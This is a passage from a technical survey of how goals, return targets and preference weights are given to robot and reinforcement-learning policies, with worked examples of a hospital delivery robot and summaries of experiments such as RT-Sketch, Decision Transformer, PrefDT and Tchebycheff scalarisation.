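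The task of pushing the cylinder and then opening the drawer failed in a different way. Success fell from 95% with a single image to 15% with one image per skill, even though the two subgoals were easy separately and should have given about 86% together. Hamm concludes that reaching the first subgoal left the arm in a position where it could not complete the second. The first image showed the cylinder correctly placed but did not require the arm to be ready for the drawer. With about two images per skill, success rose to 45%.

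Hamm had expected chains to help, because an image of the finished scene shows the final positions but not the order of the steps. On these tasks, though, the objects mostly determined the order, because the cylinder and the drawer could block each other, and the arm could take the block out of the drawer only while it was open. A policy that had learned to reach the final scene therefore had little choice of order. When two orders both work, as when the hospital robot can visit the pharmacy before or after the laundry, the final scene does not distinguish them, so a chain is worth using if the staff care about the order.

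### What a photograph adds

A goal image is a target state for which φ usually keeps everything the camera sees. It can specify exact positions and angles that would be tedious to describe, but it also specifies the lighting, the clutter and the position of every object the user did not care about. Jiang and colleagues add that images contain too much irrelevant information, while the relevant facts, such as which object is behind which, are hard to extract from the pixels.

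Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, compared photographs with hand-drawn sketches of the desired scene. They started from about 80,000 recorded runs of people remotely operating a robot arm, and used the last camera frame of each run as its goal. To get a sketch for every run, they drew 500 by hand and used these, along with an existing collection of line drawings, to train a network that turns frames into sketches. They then trained one policy on photographs and another on a mixture of sketches, edge drawings and photographs. RT-1, an earlier policy trained on the same kind of data, took written instructions.

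The three policies did about equally well on most of the six ordinary skills, each tested in 15 scenes. But the photograph policy was more likely to keep adjusting a scene that was already nearly right, sometimes knocking objects over. When the task was to move one object near another, it did this in 33% of runs, compared with 6% for the sketch policy and none for RT-1. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute this to the policy trying to match every detail of the photograph.

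The gap widened when Sundaresan and colleagues added five to nine irrelevant objects to the table. Neither the goal photographs nor the sketches showed these objects. The photograph policy's average position error was 7.95 pixels, compared with 4.78 for the sketch policy. The photograph policy also retried excessively in 67% of runs, compared with 13% for the sketch policy, and often picked up and put down the wrong object. They attributed the photograph policy's errors to the scene no longer resembling its training data.

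Sketches have weaknesses of their own. When the task was to stand a can or bottle upright, both visual policies tended to put it in the right place and stop without turning it. RT-1 did turn it, though it placed it less accurately. The photograph showed an upright can, so the format could state this end and the policy failed to follow it. An instruction that mentioned only the orientation worked better. (A sketch of the scene also differs from a path drawn over the camera image, which specifies the movement itself.)

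In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on 550 demonstrations of pushing boxes around a table. Instead of providing a goal image, the user chose one of three tasks and clicked on two points in the camera view, such as a box and the spot where it should go.

| Task | Goal image | Task label and two clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Push a box to a spot | 60% | 85% |
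| Bring two boxes together | 60% | 70% |
| Separate a box from a cluster | 30% | 65% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference in the middle row is only two successes. With three boxes on the table instead of one or two, the goal-image policy's success rate dropped to 40% on each of the first two tasks, while the policy given clicks succeeded in 70% of trials on both. Bui and colleagues suspect the way they made the goal images, though they did not test this explanation with cleaner pictures. A person performed the task and photographed the result, and on a crowded table they could easily nudge a neighbouring box by accident, so the goal image showed that box moved too. The clicks also came with a label naming the task, which the goal-image policy had to infer, so some of their advantage may be unrelated to clutter. However, a photograph can specify a box's final angle, which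 two clicks cannot.

In Hamm's experiments, by contrast, image goals worked best. Hamm also tested three more abstract kinds of goal: a sentence, a list of true-or-false facts such as "drawer closed", and a coarse grid of object positions. The images and sentences were encoded with CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a shared numerical space. With one goal for the whole task, images succeeded 73% of the time, sentences 48%, the grid 37% and the list of facts 35%. A separate policy that took raw images reached 76%.

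The abstract goals lost the most performance where their format was too coarse for the task. Placing the block on top of the drawer required height accuracy within a centimetre, but the grid's cells were about seven centimetres tall. Grid goals succeeded in 20% of these trials, compared with 90% for closing the drawer, where a rough position is enough. In chains with one goal per skill, success with sentence goals rose to 58%, slightly above the 54% for images used in the same way.

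Two features of the experiment favoured images. The camera never moved and the goal pictures came from the same simulated scenes, so neither changed lighting nor stray objects could mislead the policy. CLIP was also poor at connecting these simulated pictures with text, and in a direct test it matched a picture to its own description no more often than chance. Hamm's scoring also understates how well the sentence goals worked. On the task of pushing the cylinder and opening the drawer, five of one policy's nine failures reached the stated goal but missed a stricter geometric test. Counting them as successes would raise that policy's average from 58% to 68%.

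Irrelevant detail in a goal image doesn't always do harm. The docking robot in *GR-VIP* succeeded in all ten of its low-light trials, although it started each one directly facing the station, at most 80 centimetres away. Lighting may have mattered so little because its policy conditions on a geometric representation. Adding an instruction to the image is a less certain remedy, because the policy can then largely ignore the image, as happened in *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026).

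*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) generalizes the idea of ignoring detail by requiring an encoded goal to keep enough information to select the best possible action and discard whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. What counts as irrelevant depends on the goals people will choose later, after the encoder is fixed. If the encoder has learned to discard lighting, the robot can find the kitchen at midnight from a photograph taken at noon, but nobody can use a photograph to tell it to switch off the kitchen lights.

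## Return targets

A return target is the total score that a run should earn. It can count things that happen along the way, such as noise and delay, which a plain target state leaves out. The user supplies one number, and the reward function chosen before training determines what it counts.

### Training on runs labelled with their scores

Return-conditioned policies learn by relabelled imitation, with a score as the label. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, used this to learn from bad runs as well as good ones, since a run that scored 3 is a good example of how to score 3. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built the best-known version with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It works in four steps:

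1. Label each step of a recorded run with its *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end.
2. Train the network to predict the recorded action from the recent returns-to-go, states and actions.
3. At run time, enter a target return in place of the label.
4. Carry out the predicted action, subtract the reward it earned from the target, and repeat from the new state.

If a run earned 2, then 1, then 5, its labels are 8, 6 and 5. When a user later asks for 8 and the first action earns 2, the network next receives 6, just as it did in training.

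Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a graph on which every step subtracts a point until the walker reaches its goal. Although they trained the network only on random walks, it produced short paths when given a high target return. The transformer itself may matter little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a comparison in which RvS, a much smaller network trained in the same way, matched Decision Transformer on most benchmark datasets.

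### How much, but not of what

Suppose the hospital robot's return is the sum of its speed and quiet scores. R1 and R3 then each earn 10, and R2 earns 8. A target of 8 selects R2, even though no weighting of speed and quiet would rank it first. But a target of 10 does not distinguish R1 from R3.

As with other relabelled imitation, what the policy does with a target of 10 depends on the recordings. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the ideal policy for a target g as

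π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

β is again the mixture of behaviour in the recordings, and P(g | s, a) is the probability that a recorded run earned g after taking action a in state s. If 70 of 100 recorded trips took R1, 20 took R2 and 10 took R3, then 80 trips earned 10 points and 70 of those took R1. When the target is 10, the robot takes R1 on 87.5% of its trips, and no target makes it take R3 reliably.

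A reward that counted only quiet would help, because the routes would then earn different returns of 0, 4 and 10. But a target of 0 would mean "fast" only because the one noisy route happens to be fast. If someone opened a fourth route that was both slow and noisy, a target of 0 would fit that route too.

A designer can also encode a second fact in the return. With a penalty of 100 for entering the ward, the original totals become −90, 8 and 10, and a target of 10 selects R3 alone. The user has to know that −90 means a fast trip through the ward. The designer must choose the penalty before training, as with flags added to the state.

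### Whether the policy earns what the user asks for

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the target is hard to choose. If it is too low, the policy may imitate mediocre runs, and if it is too high, the network receives an input unlike anything in its training data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show both effects in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, where they tested RvS on recordings of simulated walking and running robots, with targets set at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's.

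| Recordings | Score at 70% | Score at 90% | Score at 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah, mediocre runs | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| Hopping robot, mediocre and expert runs | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |

Raising the return target lowered the return the cheetah earned but raised the hopping robot's, because the hopping robot's recordings included runs with high returns.

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) tested the role of the data more directly by deleting the highest-scoring runs and requesting a range of returns. Decision Transformer often missed targets in the part of the range with little data. Adding a verifier that checks candidate actions brought the returns closer to the targets. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) found a large gap between requested and earned returns in several variants of Decision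 Transformer and concluded that the target has only a marginal effect on their decisions.

A network's output can depend too little on the target because the state alone often predicts the recorded action well. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by multiplying the network's intermediate activations by an encoding of the target, which worked substantially better than supplying the target as an extra input.

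### The luck problem

A policy can also go wrong by following its target exactly. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The recordings contain both actions equally often. No safe run ever earned 10, so

π(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

A user who asks for 10 gets the gamble every time and earns 1 point on average, while asking for 5 would earn 5. This happens because conditioning on 10 leaves out the nine gambles in ten that earned nothing. More data doesn't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, a high target favours actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high average.

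A modest target does not always solve the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives either 1 or −6 with equal probability. A policy trained on random choices and conditioned on a return of 1 still takes the risky action a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17.

Sometimes no target makes the policy reliably choose the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider two actions whose reward is either 1 or 0. Suppose the good action has a 90% chance of a reward of 1 but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while the bad action has a 10% chance and makes up the rest. The runs that received 1 are then split evenly between the two actions, so a policy given a target of 1 averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other possible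 target, 0, gives an even worse result.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy can reliably achieve a target only if the target does not depend on chance events in the environment. Their method, ESPER, therefore sorts recorded runs into groups that carry no information about luck, and labels each run with its group's average return. In the first example, every safe run gets the label 5 and every gamble, won or lost, gets the label 1, so no run has the label 10 any more.

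Under ESPER, the input number stands for the average score of a way of acting, rather than the score of a single run as it did with the original labels. Most users probably want the average. But someone who owes 10 by tonight, and gains nothing from repaying half, should take the gamble, and they can specify that goal only with the original labels.

### Conditions for recovering a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove when a return-conditioned policy earns roughly what the user asks for. They consider runs of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and require three conditions:

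- *Return coverage*: from every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded runs earned the target.
- *Near-determinism*: at every step, the chance that an action has anything other than its usual reward and next state is at most ε.
- *Consistency*: the target falls by exactly the reward earned.

Given unlimited data, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H².

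For a run of 10 steps with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. If only one run in 100 earned the target, the bound rises to 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the 10 points possible. In a fully deterministic environment, ε and the shortfall are both zero. Even then, the user must know and request the highest achievable return from each starting state to get the best possible policy.

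Coverage can require a very large amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic example in which a policy needs on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded runs of H steps before it can learn to prefer the better first action, or about ten billion runs when H is 20. Methods that learn the value of each action need only enough examples of the individual moves, because they can work out the value of a long run from its parts.

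Another test used a simulated point that wandered at random but tended to drift to one side. The point earned points for reaching a central region but lost points in a larger ring around it, so hardly any recorded run had a positive total. The return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve a positive total. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the centre, though a value-learning method still did better. On a set of 25 human demonstrations of a pen-turning task, however, Decision Transformer did best of the six methods tested.

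A related weakness is that return conditioning cannot in general do *stitching*, which means combining the good parts of different runs. Suppose two recorded trips pass through the same lobby. Trip A earned 5 before the lobby and 3 after it, and trip B earned 2 and then 5. Following A to the lobby and B from there would earn 10, but no recorded trip did this. A policy given a target return of 8 follows A to the lobby, subtracts the 5 it has earned, and then follows A again to earn the remaining 3.

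Liu and colleagues fix this by dropping the consistency condition. At every step, their method, reinforced RCSL, sets the target to the highest return-to-go in the data from the current state. It starts with a target of 8 and follows A, but in the lobby it switches to a target of 5 and follows B, for a total of 10.

This one-step version can still choose badly at the start. If trip A had earned only 1 after the lobby, its total of 6 would be lower than B's 7, so the policy would follow B and earn 7. Liu and colleagues therefore also relabel the recordings. They work backwards, replacing the rest of each run with the best recorded continuation, so trip A's label becomes 5 + 5 = 10 and the policy finds the combination. They prove that in a deterministic environment, after H − 1 passes, the method matches the best policy that uses only recorded actions. On nine datasets, the one-step version's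 scores totaled 602, compared with 524 for RvS with the best of the three fixed targets.

The method does not solve the luck problem, which Liu and colleagues describe as an open limitation of this whole approach. It also computes the policy's return input from the state and the data, so the user can no longer set that number to ask for a different end.

### Matching success to the true objective

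Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains why the same idea is safe in some cases and harmful in others. Success conditioning means collecting runs, keeping the successful ones and imitating their actions. Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate of the policy that produced the runs. At each state, the relative gain from the new choice of action equals what Russo calls *action-influence*, the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean.

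If the actions' success rates are nearly the same, the gain is tiny. For example, if one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and both are equally common in the data, success conditioning raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. When the method fails this way, it barely changes the policy, so an engineer can detect the failure by comparing the old and new policies, without any new trials.

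The guarantee applies to whatever the designer counts as success. In the luck problem, the user wants a high average, but the filter keeps runs that scored 10. Russo attributes the problem to this mismatch and gives a criterion that avoids it. The criterion rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and marks each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled score, so a run that scored 5 out of 10 counts as a success half the time. The table applies this criterion and two thresholds to the safe action and the gamble.

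| What counts as success | Safe action succeeds | Gamble succeeds | New share of safe actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 50% | 3.00 |
| Random label, with probability score/10 | 50% | 10% | 83% | 4.33 |
| Score of 5 or more | 100% | 10% | 91% | 4.64 |
| Score of 10 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |

The threshold of 5 does better than the random label because it separates the two actions more sharply. Russo proves that the gain from a substitute criterion, divided by the gain from the faithful one, equals the square root of the ratio of their action-influences times the correlation between the advantages they assign to the actions. For the threshold of 10, the square root is 1.5 and the correlation is −1, so the faithful criterion's gain of 1.33 points becomes a loss of 2.

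Russo's example has 100 actions. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds lead to the reliable action much faster than the faithful criterion does. Very high thresholds select the volatile actions and lower the average reward.

Someone who raises a return target from 5 to 10 probably wants the policy to do better, but the policy then pursues a different end, the chance of scoring exactly 10. Russo's guarantee doesn't help this user, because the new target changes what counts as success.

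### One number for each objective

A target with two entries can distinguish all three hospital routes, as (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). In *The Operable Pareto Front*, Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained PrefDT, a policy that takes two-entry targets, for two simulated drones that carry computing equipment and process tasks for people on the ground. The drones can finish tasks sooner by using more energy. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes where neither objective can be improved without worsening the other, and PrefDT's user chooses a point on it at run time.

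Liao and colleagues prove that a single total becomes ambiguous as objectives are added. For fixed weights ω, a total c fits every outcome g for which

ω₁g₁ + ω₂g₂ + … + ωₙgₙ = c.

A smooth front with n objectives has n − 1 dimensions, and fixing the total generally leaves n − 2. With three objectives, the front is a surface and the outcomes with a given total form a curve on it. If the hospital robot also had a score for saving battery, a plain total of 12 could stand for (10, 1, 1), (4, 4, 4), (1, 1, 10) and many outcomes in between. With two objectives, n − 2 is zero, but fixing the total can leave more than the single point Liao and colleagues describe, because a line can cross a curve more than once. R1 and R3, for example, both have a total of 10.

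PrefDT is distilled from a search. The teacher is a simple rule with ten adjustable numbers that determine how the drones move and which tasks they take on. The evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II tried about 2,000 versions of the rule, using 606,000 seconds of simulated time, and kept an archive of 50 spread along the Pareto front. Liao and colleagues then drew trade-offs at random, matched each one to the archived rule whose results came closest, and recorded the flight. They mixed in some flights by simpler scripted rules and gave extra weight to the rules with the shortest delays. The resulting dataset has 50,000 flights, each labelled with a trade-off and with its actual delay and energy use.

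The trade-off label describes an outcome. A setting of 0.3 for delay means that delay makes up 30% of the cost, after the two objectives are rescaled to be comparable. The archived rules covered delay shares from 5.2% to 67.6%, and Liao and colleagues rejected trade-offs that fell outside this range by more than a small tolerance before recording any flights. The policy therefore never trained on a label far beyond what the teacher could achieve. A user who asks for a more extreme trade-off gets roughly the nearest end of the front.

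Handling a new trade-off takes one simulated flight, or 0.41 seconds of computing. Solving the scheduling problem again took 252 or 341 seconds, depending on the solver, and training a new policy took 988 seconds. PrefDT kept 99.7% of the front quality of the strongest teacher that Liao and colleagues could find.

They also measured whether the policy followed requests, by checking that outcomes were in the requested order and covered most of the teacher's range. In one experiment, they removed the trade-off input but kept the targets for delay and energy. Front quality rose from 90.3 to 92.0 on their scale, but the range of delays a user could obtain fell from 540 seconds to 274. Comparing front quality alone would have led to choosing the policy that was harder to steer.

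### A budget that runs down

The energy entry can also serve as a budget. If the user enters B joules, then the entry at time t is, apart from a fixed scale factor and sign,

B − (energy used before t).

If the budget is 40 kilojoules and the flight has used 25, the policy receives the remaining 15 as input. If wind makes flying take more energy, this number falls faster, and the change reaches the policy one second later. The user can revise the budget mid-flight by overwriting the entry.

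Liao and colleagues tested this by raising the energy needed for propulsion by half partway through a flight. PrefDT, the distilled policy, finished 0.6% over its energy budget on average without any new instruction. A comparable fixed rule from the teacher's archive, which does not track its energy use, finished 17% over and exceeded the budget on every flight. PrefDT could adapt because the subtraction changed its goal input as energy use rose.

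But the budget is only a target, and PrefDT went over it on 70% of those flights, usually by a little. Liao and colleagues suggest asking for less than the true limit. In their own results, asking for 90% of the budget reduced the rate of violations only from 30.5% to 23.8%, which doesn't support their claim that this gives a one-sided guarantee.

Energy needs its own entry. When Liao and colleagues combined delay and energy into one number, asking for more energy made the drones use less. They used 54.1, 51.4 and 45.2 kilojoules when asked for 70, 80 and 90. A method that trains a separate policy for each budget tracked its three budgets more closely than PrefDT did, but every new budget would require another two million steps of simulated training.

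All of these results come from one family of simulators with two objectives. The policy lost about half of its front quality when it acted on data that was one second old. At 15 operating points away from the training conditions, its worst-case front quality fell by 4.3% on average, compared with 2.6% for the rule it had learned from. The running budget corrects for unexpected energy use, but it does not make the policy robust to every change in its surroundings.

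The hospital robot could use the same method for noise, starting with an entry of 120 seconds and subtracting each noisy second. A second entry could do the same for unsafe events. If the recordings included trips with similar totals, the staff could expect about two minutes of noise, with some nights over the limit. Keeping the robot out of the ward would take a third entry for seconds spent there. As with a flag in the state, the designer would have to add this entry before training.

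## Weights on known objectives

A return target of (4, 4) specifies the outcome the hospital robot should produce. With weights, the policy finds the best outcome itself, so the user does not need to know which outcomes are possible.

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. If Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π on objective i, *linear scalarisation* combines n objectives into one score:

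J_w(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π).

If quiet matters four times as much as speed, the weights are 0.8 for quiet and 0.2 for speed. R1 then scores 2, R2 scores 4 and R3 scores 8, so the robot takes R3. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a weight sets how much one unit of its objective adds to the total. The weight's effect therefore depends on the objective's units. If the designer had scored speed from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, R1 would score 20 with the same weights and win.

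### Training one policy for every weighting

Multi-objective reinforcement learning records a separate reward for each objective. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) describe a common way to train a single policy on these rewards:

1. Draw a weight vector at random for each training episode and give it to the policy along with the state.
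2. Estimate, separately for each objective, how much better each action was than the policy's usual behaviour.
3. Multiply these estimates by the weights and add them up.
4. Make actions with a high total more likely under those weights.

At run time, the user enters the weights and can change them even in the middle of a run.

The objectives often conflict during training. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that updates that would help one objective worked against another in 36 to 53% of training steps on simulated control tasks. Adding the estimates for each objective together early let them cancel, which removed 60 to 65% of the combined signal. Their method, D³PO, limits the update for each objective separately and then applies the weights.

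They also warn that a conditioned policy can ignore its weights and settle on a safe average behaviour, so a separate test is needed to check whether behaviour tracks the weights. D³PO discourages this by penalising the policy when its actions under two nearby weightings differ by an amount out of proportion to the distance between the weightings. But the best behaviour does not always change with the weights. In the kitchen example, R1 is the best route for every speed weight above one half.

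### A route that no weighting selects

Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on quiet. The three routes score

R1: 10w,  R2: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4,  R3: 10(1 − w).

Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so R1 or R3 always scores at least 5. R2 never has the highest score. It is still on the Pareto front because R1 is faster but noisier, and R3 is quieter but slower.

Changing the units does not make R2 the best route. If a point of speed is worth a and a point of quiet is worth b, R1 and R3 score 5a + 5b on average, while R2 scores 4a + 4b. At least one of R1 and R3 must therefore score higher than R2.

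On a graph of speed against quiet, R2 lies below the straight line from R1 to R3. Linear scalarisation can select only outcomes on the outer edge of the *convex hull*, the shape a string would make if pulled tight around all the points. If R2 had scored (6, 6), it would lie above that line and would be selected for any speed weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

The weights also give the user poor control over the routes that remain. The robot takes R1 at any speed weight from 0.51 to 1, but switches to R3 at 0.49. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) reports the same pattern on a smooth curve of 10,001 possible compromises that bent inwards, as the kitchen routes do. Across 99 weightings, the weighted sum selected only the two endpoints, although every point between them was Pareto-optimal.

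### Mixing routes

Someone could object that R2 is not worth having. If the robot flips a coin each night between R1 and R3, it averages (5, 5), which beats R2 on both objectives. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general rule. A robot that follows policy π with probability λ, and π′ otherwise, has the expected returns

λJ(π) + (1 − λ)J(π′).

Mixing can therefore produce any average on the line between R1 and R3. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that the Pareto front and the convex hull contain the same policies once policies can be stochastic. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), mixing the policies found with linear weights can then produce the whole front.

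This answers the objection to linear weights only if averages are all that matter. Suppose every run has to score at least 3 for speed and 3 for quiet. R2 always passes, but the coin flip never does, because each run is either R1, with no quiet, or R3, with no speed.

In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) distinguish two ways to apply a scoring function f. One scores the average outcome, f(E[J]), and the other averages the scores of separate runs, E[f(J)]. The two are equal for a weighted sum but can differ for other functions, so a designer who uses another function has to choose between them.

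Even a user who cares only about averages cannot request the coin flip through the weights. At w = 0.5, R1, R3 and every mixture of them score 5, so training does not favor an even mixture. At any other weight, one route alone scores highest. Kubo and colleagues tried 100 weightings in an environment with four states and two actions and found only the corners of the front. The hospital staff could still get the mixture by entering a weight of 0 or 1 at random each night, but then the coin flip happens outside the policy.

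### Minimising the largest shortfall

*Tchebycheff scalarisation* can select R2. It starts from an ideal point z, which combines the best achievable value of each objective. For the three routes this is (10, 10), which no single route reaches. It then chooses the policy with the smallest value of

maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ),

the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. With equal weights, the routes compare as follows.

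| Route | Speed shortfall | Quiet shortfall | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| R2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| R3 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

R2 is the best route for any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625. R1 is best above that range and R3 below it, so changing this one input can select any of the three routes.

If the formula scores the coin flip's average outcome, (5, 5), the largest weighted shortfall is 2.5 and the coin flip beats R2. If it scores each run and then averages the scores, the coin flip gets 5 and R2 wins. Someone who wants a moderate trip every night needs run-by-run scoring, which makes training harder. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* notes that a run-by-run score of this kind does not add up over steps, so the best action can depend on what has already happened, as it does with risk aversion.

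Here the weights scale the distances from the ideal instead of setting a fixed exchange rate between speed and quiet. Improving any objective other than the one with the largest weighted shortfall may not raise a route's ranking. At equal weights, a route scoring (4, 7) would tie with R2, because both have a speed shortfall of 6. Frommann breaks such ties by adding a thousandth of the sum of the weighted shortfalls.

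The choice can also depend on routes the robot doesn't take. Suppose someone opens a noisy shortcut that scores (20, 0). The ideal point moves to (20, 10), and R2's largest weighted shortfall rises from 3 to 8, while R1's stays at 5. Equal weights then no longer select R2, although its scores are the same. Rescaling speed to its new range would prevent the change in this case.

Other non-linear scores have their own blind spots. One that Frommann tested multiplies the objectives together after raising each to a power set by its weight. A simple version for the kitchen routes is

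(speed/10)ʷ · (quiet/10)¹⁻ʷ.

R2 scores 0.4 for every w, and R1 and R3 score zero for every w strictly between 0 and 1. The user can now get the compromise but must set w to 0 or 1 to get anything else.

### Experiments with non-linear scores

The maximum in the Tchebycheff formula makes training difficult. Only the worst objective gives the network anything to learn from, and which objective is worst can change abruptly. Researchers therefore often use a smooth version, for which higher is better:

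−μ log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)/μ ).

A small μ keeps the smoothed formula close to the original, and a large μ makes it behave like a weighted sum. With equal weights and μ = 1, R2 scores −3.69 and the other routes score −5.01, so R2 wins. With μ = 10, R2 scores −9.93 and the others −9.74, so R2 loses again. Too much smoothing therefore makes the method miss the outcomes it was meant to reach.

In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) tested this trade-off on a wheeled robot that searches for objects, explores the area and tries to limit its exposure. They compared methods by *hypervolume*, the volume of all outcomes that a method's results match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. The figures are averages over eight weightings, with five training runs each.

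| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Plain Tchebycheff | 0.122 |
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff, μ = 10 | 0.200 |
| PASTA, their full method | 0.291 |

The formula that can in theory reach every Pareto-optimal outcome did worst in practice. PASTA lowers μ during training but raises it when the objectives conflict too often. It also removes conflicting parts of the updates and estimates the value of each objective separately. With those additions and μ fixed at 5, hypervolume was 0.290, so varying μ hardly mattered on average. With μ fixed at 10, close to a weighted sum, it was still 0.262. When Murillo-González and colleagues left out the step that removes conflicts, hypervolume fell to 0.187. Most of the gain over the weighted sum therefore seems to come from handling conflicts during training, and a smaller part from the shape of the score.

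PASTA also trains a separate policy for each weighting, so a new trade-off still requires retraining. Kubo and colleagues trained a single policy that takes the weights as input. They proved that, when the environment is finite and the smooth score applies to average outcomes, each weighting with no zero entries has exactly one best outcome, a small change in the weights causes only a limited change in that outcome, and every Pareto-optimal outcome is best for some weighting.

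They then compared six methods on eight simulated tasks with a fixed set of actions. Their full method had an average hypervolume rank of 1.75, compared with 4.25 for the weighted sum. On a measure of how well the outcomes serve users with different preferences, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping margins of error. The theorem does not cover neural networks. It also concerns averages, so a policy that follows it would choose the coin flip over R2.

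A non-linear score can also make results worse. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing the weighted sum with smooth Tchebycheff lowered a simulated running cheetah policy's hypervolume from 1.24 to 1.00 and its utility from 7.69 to 6.33, in the benchmark's scaled units.

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks in which a policy divides a city's resources among competing demands. They drew weights uniformly during training and used the smooth Tchebycheff score. On a simple problem whose front bulges outwards, the policy achieved the maximum possible hypervolume. On two problems with sparse rewards and inward-bending, broken fronts, it achieved only 28.2% and 29.5% of the maximum, though this was still the best of four methods. Results varied widely between training runs.

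Sparse rewards explain part of the failure. An objective might give no reward until the city produces more than five units of something, so the policy should either pass that threshold or use no resources on the objective. It sometimes stopped short, which used up resources without any reward. Also, because the true ideal point was unknown, the best reward seen so far was used in its place, so the score could change during training.

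### Priorities, thresholds and missing objectives

Suppose the staff want the quietest route available and care about speed only as a tie-breaker. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, linear weights cannot enforce such a strict priority. Imagine a variant of R3 that scores 5 for speed and 9.9 for quiet. R3 beats it only if

10(1 − w) > 5w + 9.9(1 − w),

which requires a speed weight below about 0.02. If the difference in quiet were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weight would have to be below about 0.002. Any positive weight on speed fails when the difference is small enough.

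Setting the speed weight to zero creates a different problem, because the robot has no reason to choose the faster of two equally quiet routes. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) note more generally in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that a policy can fail to improve on an objective with zero weight, even when doing so wouldn't worsen the others. If the robot chooses from a short, fixed list of routes, there is a smallest nonzero difference in quiet between them, so a small enough positive weight on speed reproduces the strict priority of quiet over speed.

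Another common request is a threshold, such as "score at least 4 for quiet, then go as fast as possible". One way to apply it is to cap quiet scores at 4, compare the routes on the capped score, and break ties by speed. R1 fails the threshold, R2 and R3 tie at 4, and R2 wins because it is faster. If the staff raise the threshold to 6, R3 wins. The goal input is now the threshold, and no linear weights can reproduce its effect here.

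A threshold on the average alone lets quiet nights offset noisy ones, as the limit on average noise does. The robot can average 6 on speed by taking R1 on 60% of nights and R3 on the rest. *gTLO* (2022) proposes a non-linear method and notes that earlier methods that could generalise across preferences relied on linear scores.

No weighting or threshold can add an objective that is missing from the vector, such as keeping off freshly mopped floors. If the robot can follow R2 over dry or wet tiles and scores (4, 4) either way, every weighted sum and every Tchebycheff score is the same for both versions. The designer would have to add a third reward and a third weight before training.

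The objectives also have a fixed direction. If the staff decide the robot should make some noise so that visitors hear it coming, the lowest weight they can put on quiet is zero, which makes the robot indifferent to noise but doesn't lead it to make any. Policies that take weights on learned features are also limited to combining the features they have.

### Preference weights in language models

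Developers of language models face similar trade-offs between objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A separate reward model, usually a network trained on human judgements, scores each one. The most direct approach trains a new language model for every weighting. Lee and colleagues describe several cheaper alternatives. In Rewarded Soups, from 2023, Ramé and colleagues train one model per objective and average their parameters in proportion to the weights:

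θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

With model averaging, a new weighting needs no training, but the averaged model has not been optimised for that weighting. Rewards-in-Context, from 2024, uses a single model and writes a desired score for each objective into the prompt. This is closer to a return target with several entries than to a set of weights, and it requires knowing the range of each reward in advance.

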